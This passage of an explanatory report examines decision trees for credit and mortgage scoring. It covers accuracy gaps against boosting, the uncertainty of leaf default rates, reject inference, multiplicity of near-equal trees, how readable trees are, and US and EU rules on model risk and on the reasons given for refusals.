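The Irish results suggest smooth effects that add up. The additive model included no combinations of features and still came close to boosting in accuracy. Risk rose with the loan-to-value ratio and with the loan's size relative to income, though not in a straight line. But combinations matter too. *Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019), a Bank of England working paper, analysed a machine-learning model of mortgage defaults and found that the loan-to-value ratio and the current interest rate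 were among the main drivers, but that the explanations varied significantly between groups of loans.

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured how much accuracy a readable formula loses as it is simplified step by step. On 395,492 consumer loans, of which 10% defaulted, they scored each version by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random ranking scores about 0.10. The full formula with 42 features scored 0.886, and a version with only about seven of them scored 0.885. Replacing each remaining feature with a single yes-or-no condition and adding up points cut the score to 0.329.

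A real scorecard or tree would lose less accuracy than that. The researchers split every feature at its median instead of looking for a better cut, because they wanted to isolate the effect of discarding exact values. Their features also included total payments and interest received so far, which are unknown when someone applies. Still, the losses rank in the same order as in the invented example. Removing most features reduces a model's accuracy less than removing fine distinctions on the important ones.

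### Trees with better questions

One way to recover lost accuracy is to let each question use several features. *Inherently interpretable machine learning for credit scoring* (Tu and Wu, 2025) tests optimal trees with hyperplane splits, which compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off. On four public credit datasets, these trees significantly outperformed ordinary trees and logistic regression, and on some of the datasets they matched or beat ensembles.

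Splitting on a weighted sum could have helped with Feldman and Gross's data, which lacked the loan-to-value ratio. The question "is the loan minus 0.9 times the property value above zero?" tests whether that ratio is above 90%. But most weighted sums have no such familiar meaning. Tu and Wu consider their trees more interpretable than ordinary ones, but a question that adds up five features is itself a small scorecard, and a tree with seven such questions is hard to check by hand.

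Other methods keep the scorecard and borrow rules from trees. Penalised logistic tree regression takes yes-or-no conditions from short trees and gives each one a weight. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) tested this method and an additive model on loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. With the number of features cut by 88.5% to 10, both performed comparably to XGBoost. De Lange, de Bock and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Quest for Interpretability and Performance in Credit Scoring*, combined tree rules with smooth curves. Their models beat traditional readable ones and were competitive with the best of the others.

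### Is the gap worth closing?

A lender might reasonably accept a tree that ranks borrowers slightly less accurately if it can explain and correct the tree, because the gap is small and may not be reliable. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the tree's AUC was 0.025 lower than XGBoost's, but it varied by about 0.036 from one tenth of the data to another. Fitzpatrick and Mues tested their models on loans from the same year as the training loans. They warned that the mix of good and bad borrowers may have shifted during the crisis, so a small advantage from 2011 might not last into calmer years.

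However, much of this evidence is about scorecards and additive models. It shows that a readable model can be nearly as accurate as boosting, but a small tree is often not the most accurate readable model.

Small differences in accuracy can also be expensive, as Fitzpatrick and Mues pointed out. Suppose 3% of 10,000 applicants would default, a repaid loan earns $7,000 and a default costs $93,000, as before. Approving everyone earns $40.0 million. In the six-feature example, the eight-leaf tree has one leaf above the 7% threshold, with 703 people and a default rate of 9%. Refusing them raises the profit to $41.4 million. A model that used the exact values would raise it to $46.2 million.

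Applicants would also gain from the more accurate model. If it refused 703 people, as the tree did, it would catch about 45 more defaulters and turn away about 45 fewer people who would have repaid. These figures do not cover how the gains would be divided between racial groups.

The 12-point gap in this example is as wide as the largest gap between a single tree and an ensemble in the tests above. With a gap of 2.5 points, from 0.80 to 0.775, a smooth score would lose about $1.3 million on the same applicants, or $130 per applicant. That is about 3% of the lender's profit, which would pay for a better model at a large lender but perhaps not at one that makes a few hundred loans a year.

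## How far can the default rate of one group be trusted?

The accuracy tests above measure a model's performance across all its borrowers. But the decision to refuse a loan depends on the default rate of a single leaf, which can be badly wrong even when the model ranks borrowers well overall.

### Twelve defaults in 300 loans

Suppose 12 of the 300 past loans in a leaf defaulted, a rate of 4%. A lender that refuses groups with default rates above 5% would approve applicants in this leaf. But if the true risk were 6%, 300 loans would still produce 12 or fewer defaults about one time in 12. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95% of samples, runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%, so the true rate could be well below or well above the lender's limit.

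The interval narrows slowly as the number of loans in a leaf grows. A leaf with a 4% default rate needs about 1,800 loans, including 73 defaults, before its whole interval lies below 5%. Even leaf A in the first invented tree, with 72 defaults in 600 loans, has an interval of 9.6% to 14.8%, which includes that lender's 10% limit.

A lender that cares only about average profit should still act on its best estimate of a leaf's default rate, but for a small leaf the raw rate is not the best estimate. A common remedy is to add imaginary loans to the leaf that default at the rate of the larger group above it in the tree. If that rate is 7%, adding 100 such loans to a leaf with 12 defaults among 300 loans raises its estimated rate from 4% to (12 + 7)/(300 + 100), or 4.75%. For a leaf with one loan, which defaulted, the estimate drops from 100% to 7.9%. The lender can choose how many loans to add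 by checking which number gives the best predictions on loans not used to build the tree.

### Why extreme leaves look too extreme

That interval is valid only if the lender defined the group before looking at who defaulted. CART instead uses the defaults to search for the groups whose default rates differ most.

If 20 occupations had 300 loans each and all had a true default rate of 4%, the highest observed rate among them would be about 6% by chance alone. CART might well split off that occupation, and the lender would then calculate the new leaf's default rate from the same loans, so the rate would be too high. For the same reason, the rates calculated for safe leaves are too low.

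In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated 2,000 datasets at each of three signal strengths and calculated ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the average of a group that a tree had found. When the features predicted nothing, the intervals contained the true average only 36% of the time. This rose to 89% with a medium signal and 91% with a strong one. In a mortgage tree, an early split on credit score probably has a strong enough signal for these intervals to be reliable. They are less reliable for groups formed by lower splits, which use weaker features and fewer loans.

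The simplest remedy is to choose the questions with half the loans and calculate the leaf rates from the other half. Ordinary confidence intervals are then valid because the second half was not used to create the leaves, but each step has only half the defaults. In *Tree-Values*, Neufeld, Gao and Witten (2021) argue that this produces a worse tree and propose a correction that uses all the data for both steps.

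Their method finds which gaps between two neighbouring leaves would still have led CART to produce those leaves, with the rest of the data fixed. In one of their examples, CART would have found the same two groups if the gap had been between 1.8 and 19.8 in one direction or between 0.9 and 34.9 in the other, but not if it had been near zero. The method therefore compares the observed gap only with gaps that would have produced the same leaves. It uses the same idea to give an interval for a single leaf.

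The calculation assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve with a known spread, but default is a yes-or-no outcome. Corrections of this kind can also leave so little information that the interval is too wide to use. A lender with many loans is better off splitting its data.

### How two borrowers can change the tree

In the earlier sample of 1,000 loans with 50 defaults, splitting on low credit scores had a gain of 0.00250. Splitting on whether the debt-to-income ratio is above 45% separates 250 loans with 33 defaults from 750 with 17, a gain of 0.00224, so CART splits on the credit score first.

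If one borrower with a low score and modest debts had repaid instead of defaulting, and one with a good score and heavy debts had defaulted instead of repaying, the gains would be 0.00226 for the score and 0.00247 for the debt ratio, so the tree would start with the debt ratio. If the lender stops after one question, an applicant with a score of 640 and a debt ratio of 30% belongs to a group with a 15% default rate under the original tree and a 2.1% rate under the new one.

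In their March draft, Feldman and Gross traced this instability to strongly correlated features, which can make several splits almost equally good and the choice between them "rather arbitrary". They added that the change hardly affects how well the tree separates good borrowers from bad, and warned users not to read too much into where a feature appears. The change still matters to an applicant whose decision it reverses. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) note that a person refused by one model and approved by an equally accurate one may have grounds to question the decision. They also cite evidence that such disagreements are most common near the decision threshold.

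### Listing the near-equal trees

Newer programs can list all the small trees that are nearly as good as the best one. Researchers call this list a Rashomon set. If the best tree has a total penalty of 0.100 for errors and leaves, and the lender accepts a penalty up to 5% higher, the set contains every tree with a penalty of 0.105 or less. With ten yes-or-no features and four levels, the set may contain more than a trillion trees.

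*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a program, SORTD, that produces the trees in order of quality, so a user can stop after the best hundred. It finds the best tree first, then builds the others from ranked lists of partial trees. Suppose the two best partial trees on the left branch have penalties of 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best on the right have 0.10 and 0.32. The best combination has a total penalty of 0.20, the next 0.42 and the one after that 0.50. The program extends each list only when it needs another entry. In tests on 30 benchmark datasets, it usually took under 10 seconds, even for trees of five levels.

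A hundred trees may be enough for some purposes, such as ranking features by importance. Arslan and colleagues found that the top five features from the best 100 trees closely matched the top five from the best 10,000 on 26 of 29 datasets. The top five from the single best tree closely matched them on 19.

SORTD accepts only yes-or-no features, so the user has to divide credit scores and incomes into ranges first. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) found in *ArborEnum* that coarse ranges can hide good trees, important features and people for whom equally good trees give conflicting predictions. Their program searches the original cut-offs instead. On a credit dataset with 174,581 possible cut-offs, its fastest approximate version took about a minute, while the exact version exceeded its limit of 100 hours or 128 gigabytes of memory. When the researchers added cut-offs gradually, the important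 features usually appeared early, but the number of people with conflicting predictions took longer to settle. A lender that used coarse ranges would probably underestimate how many applicants get a different answer from an equally good tree.

The lender should also judge which trees are "equally good" by its own costs instead of plain accuracy, as with a single optimal tree. SORTD can rank trees by those costs.

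From the list, a lender can pick a tree that is shorter or that avoids a feature it finds hard to verify. It can also run an applicant through the best hundred trees. If 97 approve, the choice of tree hardly matters, but if 55 approve and 45 refuse, the file should go to a human underwriter. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes that providers of decision-support systems in the European Union measure and report such conflicts for individuals.

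Conflicts may be less common than the number of trees suggests. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, compared similarly accurate models of reoffending and found that the models agreed about individual inmates much more often than in the theoretical worst case. They recommend giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models predicts. A lender that did this would lose money on some of the groups it approved, because the lowest of a hundred estimates is too low on average, just as the highest rate among 20 occupations was too high.

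Haghighat and colleagues instead reconcile the models by finding the two that disagree most, checking which did worse on held-back cases where the two disagreed, correcting that one, and repeating. This often brought disagreement close to zero without much loss of accuracy, and a lender could then fit one readable model to the agreed predictions. But agreement only shows that the choice of model no longer matters, and all the models could still be wrong about people missing from the data.

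### The applicants nobody lent to

Lending Club, the American online lender, required a credit score of at least 660 in 2012. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications from that year in the company's public files, of which 53,367 became loans. Another 180,903, or 46%, had scores below 660, and none of them became loans. No statistical method can determine from these files alone how often applicants with scores below 660 would have repaid.

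A tree doesn't show when an applicant falls outside the range of its training data. If its lowest leaf is "score below 680" and every loan in it came from a borrower with a score between 660 and 679, the tree still gives the same default rate to an applicant with a score of 560. A logistic regression would at least continue its slope and predict a higher risk, although the slope may be wrong too.

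The other problem is harder to see because the leaf contains both approved and refused applicants. Say 1,000 people fit a leaf's description, and an underwriter approved 600 of them after reading their files. If 5% of those 600 defaulted, and 12% of the other 400 would have defaulted had they been approved, the rate for the whole group is 7.8%. If the lender accepts default rates up to 7%, it should lend to the applicants in this leaf whom the underwriter approves, but refuse the whole leaf if the tree replaces the underwriter.

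### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

Lenders have long tried to fill this gap with reject inference methods, each of which relies on an assumption that approved loans cannot verify. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could test these methods properly in *Fighting Sampling Bias* because Monedo, a company that made very small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally refuse. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those the company had chosen in the usual way.

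Monedo had historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If those rates applied here, about 73% to 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted. Most refusals would then have been right, but at least about one in six refused applicants would have repaid.

The table gives the results on the random sample. The last column is the share of bad loans a lender would get by accepting the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

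| Method | Assumption about refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | They resemble approved borrowers with the same features | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count them all as bad | None would have repaid | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them with the existing model | The model's predictions hold for them | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | They are riskier than approved borrowers with similar scores, by a margin the analyst sets | 0.804 | 24.0% |
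| Reweighting | The approved borrowers most like them can stand in for them | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Two-step Heckman model | Unrecorded causes of refusal and of default are linked in a way the model can estimate | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | The model can safely label those who are neither too similar to approved borrowers nor too different | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Kozodoi and colleagues developed the last method. It was significantly better than the others on AUC and on bad loans, but it raised the AUC by less than two points. They conclude that reject inference has modest potential.

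They found a much larger problem in how lenders test their models. When they tested on approved borrowers alone, the AUC was off by about 12 points from its value for the full population. The error fell to about one point when they included refused applicants, assigned them outcomes at random based on the risks predicted by an earlier scorecard, and averaged the results over many draws. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), using data on consumer loans, also concludes that missing outcomes matter for both building and testing a model. Most of the AUCs in the previous section come from people who already had loans, so they may not show how well the same models would rank all applicants.

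A more ambitious approach is to look for a feature that predicts default but did not affect the lender's decision, which would let a statistician separate default risk from the lender's selection. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examined 9,780 consumer-credit applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. An earlier analysis that he co-wrote had used the number of months at the applicant's current address. This had no visible effect on acceptance, but Bücker found that it hardly predicted default either. None of the bank's 13 features met both conditions, nor did any of six in Lending Club's 2014 records. This is to be expected, since a lender that notices that a feature predicts default will use it.

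A lender could measure a group's default rate directly by approving some of its applicants at random, but this is expensive for mortgages. In the earlier example, the lender lost $5,000 per loan on a group with a 12% default rate, so 300 test loans would cost about $1.5 million. If 36 of them defaulted, the 95% confidence interval for the default rate would still run from 8.8% to 16.2%.

*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) uses two substitutes for the missing mortgage repayment records of refused applicants in the United States. The first is whether they fell behind on other debts, such as car loans. Among approved borrowers, this measure was highly correlated with mortgage default. The second is the loans made just before regulators examine banks under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages lending across a bank's whole community. Banks lend more freely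 at these times, so some of their borrowers would otherwise have been refused. These loans show how applicants close to the cut-off repay, but provide little information about people far below it.

### Loans from different years

The intervals above treat each loan as a separate piece of evidence. But loans from the same year share the same economy, so a fall in house prices can affect all of them. The 39.3 million loans that Elzayn and colleagues followed came from 18 loan years with only one national housing crash, so they are much weaker evidence about crashes than 39.3 million independent loans would be.

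A fall in house prices affects some leaves more than others. After a 15% fall, a borrower who started with a loan of 95% of the home's value owes 112% of its new value, while one who started at 60% owes 71%. If both lose their jobs, only the second can clear the debt by selling the house. Multiplying every leaf's rate by the same factor would therefore not correct the tree.

A leaf of borrowers with high loan-to-value ratios might default at 6% in calm years and 20% for loans made just before a crash (both figures are invented). If a quarter of the records come from the bad years, the leaf's overall rate is 9.5%, which matches neither period. A lender that refuses loans with an expected default rate above 7% should refuse this leaf if it thinks the chance of a crash is above one in 14. The break-even chance is lower if the lender allows for larger losses on each default after house prices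 fall. The tree does not forecast house prices, so the lender needs a separate forecast.

Default rates can also change without a crash. By the counts in *Hidden Tails* and Bücker's study, 16.2% of Lending Club's 2012 loans and 18.4% of its 2014 loans defaulted. Sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points for 2012 and smaller for 2014. The minimum score was about the same in both years, but the company made four times as many loans in 2014 and may have lent to different people. These loans show how much a lender's default rate can change in two years, but because they were personal loans, they don't show how default rates in a mortgage tree's leaves respond to house prices.

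Payment relief changes what a default rate measures. In March 2020 the CARES Act let Americans with federally backed mortgages pause payments for up to 180 days, and then ask for 180 more. Lenders generally had to keep reporting these borrowers to the credit bureaus as current if they were current when the pause began. A borrower who skipped three payments might therefore count as 90 days behind in the loan servicer's records but as current in a credit file, so a leaf's default rate could rise in one source and fall in the other.

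The lender's own rule can also change the groups. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a cycle in which a decision-maker publishes a model, people respond to it, and the decision-maker sees outcomes only for those it accepts. In the first invented tree, applicants just above a 90% loan-to-value ratio had a good reason to borrow the extra down payment they needed from a relative. If 100 of them moved from leaf A to leaf B and kept their 12% default risk, leaf B's default rate would rise from 5% to about 5.5%.

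A lender can guard against some of this by growing the tree on older loans and calculating the leaf rates on newer ones. This also removes the bias from choosing splits and estimating rates on the same data. The lender should also report each leaf's rate by loan year, because a rate that has stayed near 4% for ten years is more trustworthy than one that averages 4% but has swung between 1% and 9%. A loan made in December 2026 has no 24-month outcome until December 2028, though, so until then the lender has to rely on early signs, such as how many borrowers in the leaf miss a payment in their first six months.

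## What can a lender, an examiner and a refused applicant read from a tree?

A lender that has chosen a decision tree must still get its staff to apply it, defend it to examiners and give reasons to the applicants it refuses. A tree that fits on a page makes these tasks easier, but less so than its simplicity suggests. People may read the same rules more reliably in a table, and a refused applicant's path through the tree does not always show which change would lead to approval.

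### Do people understand trees best?

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, gave people the same kind of problem as decision tables, yes-or-no trees, if-then rules, and rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off. With decision tables, people answered significantly more accurately, faster and more confidently, and the participants voted tables the easiest format to use. The participants had little experience with such models, so loan officers who use them every day might do better with trees.

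A decision table lists the possible combinations of answers and the result for each. The invented tree with leaves A to D becomes a table with four rows, and a loan officer looks up the applicant's row instead of following branches. The table has the same rules as the tree, so a lender can use it without losing accuracy. The format works best for small trees, because seven yes-or-no questions have 128 combinations and only some of them can be merged.

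In *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people 98 questions about trees. Difficulty depended most on how far down the tree a reader had to go to find the answer. By that standard, Feldman and Gross's second tree, which has seven leaves, is harder to use than a balanced tree of similar size, because its questions form a single chain. Borrowers in their sample needed 3.4 questions on average, and more than a quarter needed all six. A balanced tree with eight leaves classifies every borrower with three questions. CART's pruning penalty counts only leaves, so it does not reflect this difference.

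A test at the University of Amsterdam used readers more like the people who would use a credit model. Lumadjeng and colleagues surveyed 36 people, including 14 with a background in finance or risk and 20 who worked only in AI research. Each person saw a loan-default model and a fraud model in four formats: a formula, a sentence listing which features raise the risk, a scorecard, and a count of the warning signs present. Between 92% and 100% of answers about how a feature affects the prediction were right. All three simpler formats seemed easier than the formula.

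Preferences differed by profession. The finance group chose the sentence 57% of the time, the scorecard or count 29%, and the formula 14%. The AI researchers chose the scorecard or count 72% of the time and the sentence 18%. The finance group had only 14 people making two choices each, so its 57% represents 16 of 28 choices. None of the formats was a tree, and participants did not have to decide any applications.

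The sentence format that finance professionals liked best would also be hard to use on its own. The sentence for the loan model predicts default from seven features, including high total interest received and low total payments, but doesn't define "high" or "low", so a loan officer would still need the formula. But it does show that, oddly, high income counts as a sign of default. A lender would want to ask why, and could easily have missed this in the original formula, which has 42 features.

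### A short tree, ten neural networks and two reviewers

People can also use a complex model to improve a readable one. Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, used 4,445 short-term loans to UK borrowers, 29% of whom defaulted. They grew a "fast and frugal" tree, which decides some applications at every question, as Feldman and Gross's second tree does. Its five questions covered years in the current job, past defaults, whether the job was fixed, home ownership and savings. The tree immediately approved anyone with more than five years in the job. Of the 404 test borrowers in that group, 50 (12%) defaulted.

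The researchers then trained ten neural networks on the same five features and plotted how the predicted risk changed with each one. The plots gave them reasons to doubt the tree. Five years in a job lowered the predicted risk by only about a third compared with a new job, and halving it took ten years. A fixed job hardly lowered the risk for a borrower who had no savings.

Gadzinski and Castello revised the tree by hand. In the first revision, they moved the question about a fixed job from third place to last. In the second, they also refused applicants with five to ten years in the job and a previous default, and required some savings from applicants who would otherwise have qualified through a fixed job.

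The table shows averages over 100 random splits of the data. The researchers describe sensitivity as the share of defaulters caught, but their figures are consistent only if it is the share of good borrowers approved, so the table uses that meaning.

| Model | Defaulters refused | Good borrowers approved | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original short tree | 63.5% | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| First revision | 36.4% | 92.4% | 76.6% |
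| Second revision | 41.9% | 90.2% | 76.6% |
| CART tree, all features | 28.9% | 91.9% | 75.1% |
| Logistic regression, all features | 47.0% | 91.5% | 79.1% |

The revisions raised accuracy by four points, mostly by approving more people. Approving everyone would have been 71% accurate. For every 100 applicants, the original tree refuses 17 good borrowers and approves 11 defaulters, while the second revision refuses 7 and approves 17. The original tree is therefore cheaper for the lender if a default costs more than about 1.6 times as much as a false denial, as it does in most lending. The logistic regression might beat both trees at a stricter threshold, but the table doesn't show results for one.

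The networks revealed real weaknesses in the tree, but the reviewers judged the repairs by overall accuracy, which doesn't reflect the lender's costs. The reviewers were the researchers themselves, so the study doesn't show how well a bank's credit staff would do with the same plots.

### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

An examiner can check a small tree completely. For leaf A of the invented tree, the lender would provide the 600 loan files, and the examiner would confirm that each borrower had a credit score below 660 and a loan-to-value ratio above 90%, then count the 72 defaults. The examiner would repeat this for the other three leaves. The examiner can then ask how the default rate in each leaf has changed by loan year and whether the rate's confidence interval includes the lender's limit.

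Predicted risk can jump at the boundary between two leaves. An applicant with a loan-to-value ratio of 94% and a debt-to-income ratio of 40% has a predicted risk of 12% with a credit score of 659 and 1.4% with a score of 660. One point can't change the actual risk that much. The tree doesn't use the loan-to-value ratio for applicants with high scores, so leaf D mixes borrowers with large and small down payments. An examiner could ask the lender for the default rate of the borrowers in leaf D with loan-to-value ratios above 90%.

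An examiner can also check whether the predicted risk ever falls when a risk factor gets worse. Chen and colleagues consider it essential that lending models never behave this way, and say that decision trees are hard to adapt to this requirement. In a small tree, at least, the examiner can easily check it by comparing leaves across different branches. Suppose leaf C had a default rate of 6% instead of 4%. An applicant with a loan-to-value ratio of 80% and a debt-to-income ratio of 50% would then move from leaf B to leaf C by improving her score from 659 to 660, and her predicted risk would rise from 5% to 6%. Neither branch would look wrong on its own. The scikit-learn library now has an option that prevents such reversals while the tree grows.

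None of these checks covers the applicants the lender refused in the past, whose outcomes are missing from every leaf.

### How far does a new model depart from a trusted tree?

Examiners can also use a small tree as a reference for checking a model that is harder to read. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) proposes finding the applicant for whom a new model's prediction differs most from that of a trusted reference model. The search covers all the applicants the new model might plausibly be used on, including unusual ones, because a model's worst errors often involve cases that were rare in its training data.

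If both models are trees, the largest difference between their predictions takes little calculation. Each tree gives one prediction per leaf, so we only need to compare pairs of leaves, one from each tree, that the same applicant could belong to. Suppose a lender wants to replace the invented tree with one that ignores credit scores and has three leaves, with default rates of 7%, 3% and 1%. The table gives the difference in percentage points for each pair.

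| Reference leaf | New leaf: loan-to-value above 85% (7%) | New leaf: loan-to-value 85% or less, debt-to-income above 40% (3%) | New leaf: loan-to-value 85% or less, debt-to-income 40% or less (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (12%) | 5.0 | no overlap | no overlap |
| B (5%) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| C (4%) | 3.0 | 1.0 | no overlap |
| D (1.4%) | 5.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Of the nine gaps between the models' predictions, the largest is for borrowers with good scores, modest debts and small down payments. With a 10% limit, a lender would approve those borrowers using either tree. The choice of tree changes decisions only in leaf A, where the gap is smaller. An examiner should therefore look at the gaps that cross the lender's limit as well as the largest one.

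For an additive model, the program goes through the reference leaves one at a time and finds the value of each feature that raises the prediction most, then the value that lowers it most. For a random forest or boosted trees, it has to search combinations of leaves from many trees. Wei and colleagues stopped that search after two hours, by which time it might have found only upper and lower bounds on the largest difference.

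A test of the method used HMDA data on American mortgage applications from 2018. The reference tree had eight leaves, split first on the debt-to-income ratio, and predicted lenders' approvals with an AUC of 0.75. The additive model used for comparison reached about 0.80.

One large disagreement between the tree and the additive model concerned applicants with debt-to-income ratios above 52%. The tree gave them a low chance of approval, but the additive model rated some of them highly because they had requested a preapproval. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might prefer the tree's prediction.

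The tree's prediction most exceeded the additive model's in a leaf where the tree gave every applicant an approval probability of 0.652. The additive model gave much lower figures to applicants in that leaf with low incomes, cheap houses, loans of about 100% of the home's value, and debt-to-income ratios near 52%. An expert might prefer the additive model here, since the tree treated weak and strong applications alike. The 0.652 corresponds to an actual approval rate of about 96%, because the researchers gave approvals and denials equal total weight although lenders had approved nearly 93% of the applications.

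No mortgage expert took part, and the reference tree summarized lenders' past decisions. An examiner who treated it as safe would be checking the new model against those decisions, good or bad. A tree grown from defaults would be a better reference for risk. Wei and colleagues warn that someone could choose a reference model that hides a new model's problems, and that a large difference between the two is a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault.

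For the additive and logistic models, the largest difference was larger when the program could also consider applicants slightly different from those in the test records, so testing on past applicants alone would have understated the differences.

### Trees that copy another model

A lender that already has a complex model can grow a tree to imitate it. Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2018), in *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring*, did this at the Spanish bank BBVA with 1,328 mortgages it had granted in Mexico in 2015. They generated a million artificial applicants by drawing random values for each feature, classified them with the original model, and grew a tree on the results. Copying a model has an advantage over learning from loans because the researcher can generate as many examples as needed and the original model always classifies identical applicants the same way.

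The first original model was a logistic regression on features that the researchers had built to imitate an analyst's work. It classified 77% of the test loans correctly, compared with 71% for its copy. The second was a set of boosted trees, which classified 79% correctly, compared with 73.9% for its copy. The figures for the copies are averages over 100 runs.

Borrowers had repaid 77% of the loans, so a lender that approved everyone would have been right about 77% of the time. Both copies were less accurate than that, and the first original model was no more accurate. The test set had about 266 loans, so the two-point advantage of the boosted trees amounts to five or six loans.

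A copy's accuracy is also a poor measure of how often it agrees with the original. If one model is right 79% of the time and the other 73.9%, they disagree on at least 5.1% of the loans and possibly as many as 47%. Unceta and colleagues show that the copy and the boosted trees rely on mostly the same features, but this doesn't establish how often they reach the same decision.

A tree that copies a complex model can agree with it on most applicants and still fail to explain many of its refusals. Suppose the model refuses 700 of 10,000 applicants and the tree refuses 650, of whom 450 are the same people. The two agree on 95.5% of applicants, but the tree approves 250 of the 700 people the model refused. A loan officer who used the tree to write the refusal letters would have to invent reasons for those 250, more than a third of the refusals.

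This problem disappears if the lender lets the copy make the decisions, as Unceta and colleagues intended. The path through the copy is then the true reason for each refusal, as in any ordinary tree. But they put no limit on the copy's size, and a tree grown on a million invented applicants may have too many leaves for anyone to read. The copy also learned only the original's yes-or-no answers, so its leaves don't contain default rates that a lender could compare with a new threshold.

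### What supervisors expect

American bank examiners worked from a guidance letter on model risk, SR 11-7, from 2011 until April 2026, when three federal bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

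The regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based processes that don't use such theories. FHA's old rule on scores below 620 and debt ratios above 43% would probably fall outside the definition. A tree that CART grew from loan records probably falls inside it, although a bank could argue that a tree with only four leaves is not complex.

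Where theory is less useful for checking a model's design, the guidance suggests using measures of interpretability or comparing the model with others. It also covers checking predictions against actual outcomes and monitoring the model as conditions change. A small tree suits all of these checks because an examiner can compare each leaf's predicted default rate with the actual rate among newer loans. The regulators note that banks may not receive the code or data behind a vendor's model, but they still expect banks to understand how it works and how well it performs.

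The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators also planned to ask for public comments on how banks use AI. The OCC (2026) has a separate framework for examining banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in credit decisions. It covers human control, testing and documentation, most of which would be simple for a four-leaf tree.

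Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported in September that the umbrella group for state bank regulators had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, including many too small for the federal guidance to cover, and license the independent mortgage companies that federal bank regulators don't supervise.

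In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. A lender must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before it first uses such a system. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a lender's decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's definition of an AI system probably includes a tree grown from loan records but not cut-offs that officials chose by hand.

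Under the Act, most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, with December 2027 as the latest date for credit scoring. A lender should check the current text before relying on either date.

### The reasons a refused applicant must get

For decades, American loan applicants have had a right to know why they were refused. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

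Under the official commentary on the rule, a lender's reasons must match the factors it actually considered and include all the principal ones. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "loan-to-value ratio" would be acceptable without any mention of 90%.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) concluded in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders had to give specific reasons even if their algorithms were too complicated for them to identify those reasons easily. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, this covered creditors that used such algorithms in any aspect of their credit decisions. The bureau added in a 2023 circular that a lender could not just tick the closest item on a sample form if that item was not the real reason.

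The CFPB has withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* dates the 2022 circular's withdrawal to 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular in the same withdrawal. The circulars only interpreted the law, so their withdrawal did not remove the duty to give specific reasons. A lender with a complex model now has less guidance on how the bureau would apply that duty.

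### Turning a path into reasons

The applicant with a score of 640 and a loan-to-value ratio of 94% reached leaf A after two questions. An accurate notice would name her credit score and loan-to-value ratio but not her debts, which played no part in the decision.

The lender would have approved her if either answer had been different, so there is no good way to say which was the main reason. The score question comes first in the tree because it best divided the 10,000 past borrowers, but that doesn't make her score a bigger problem than her down payment.

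Even when the tree is readable, "credit score" explains little, because the score comes from another company's model. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to disclose the score it used and the main factors behind it, but those explanations can be confusing. Chen and colleagues describe a consumer who might be praised for using little credit and also warned that having fewer than five open accounts looks risky.

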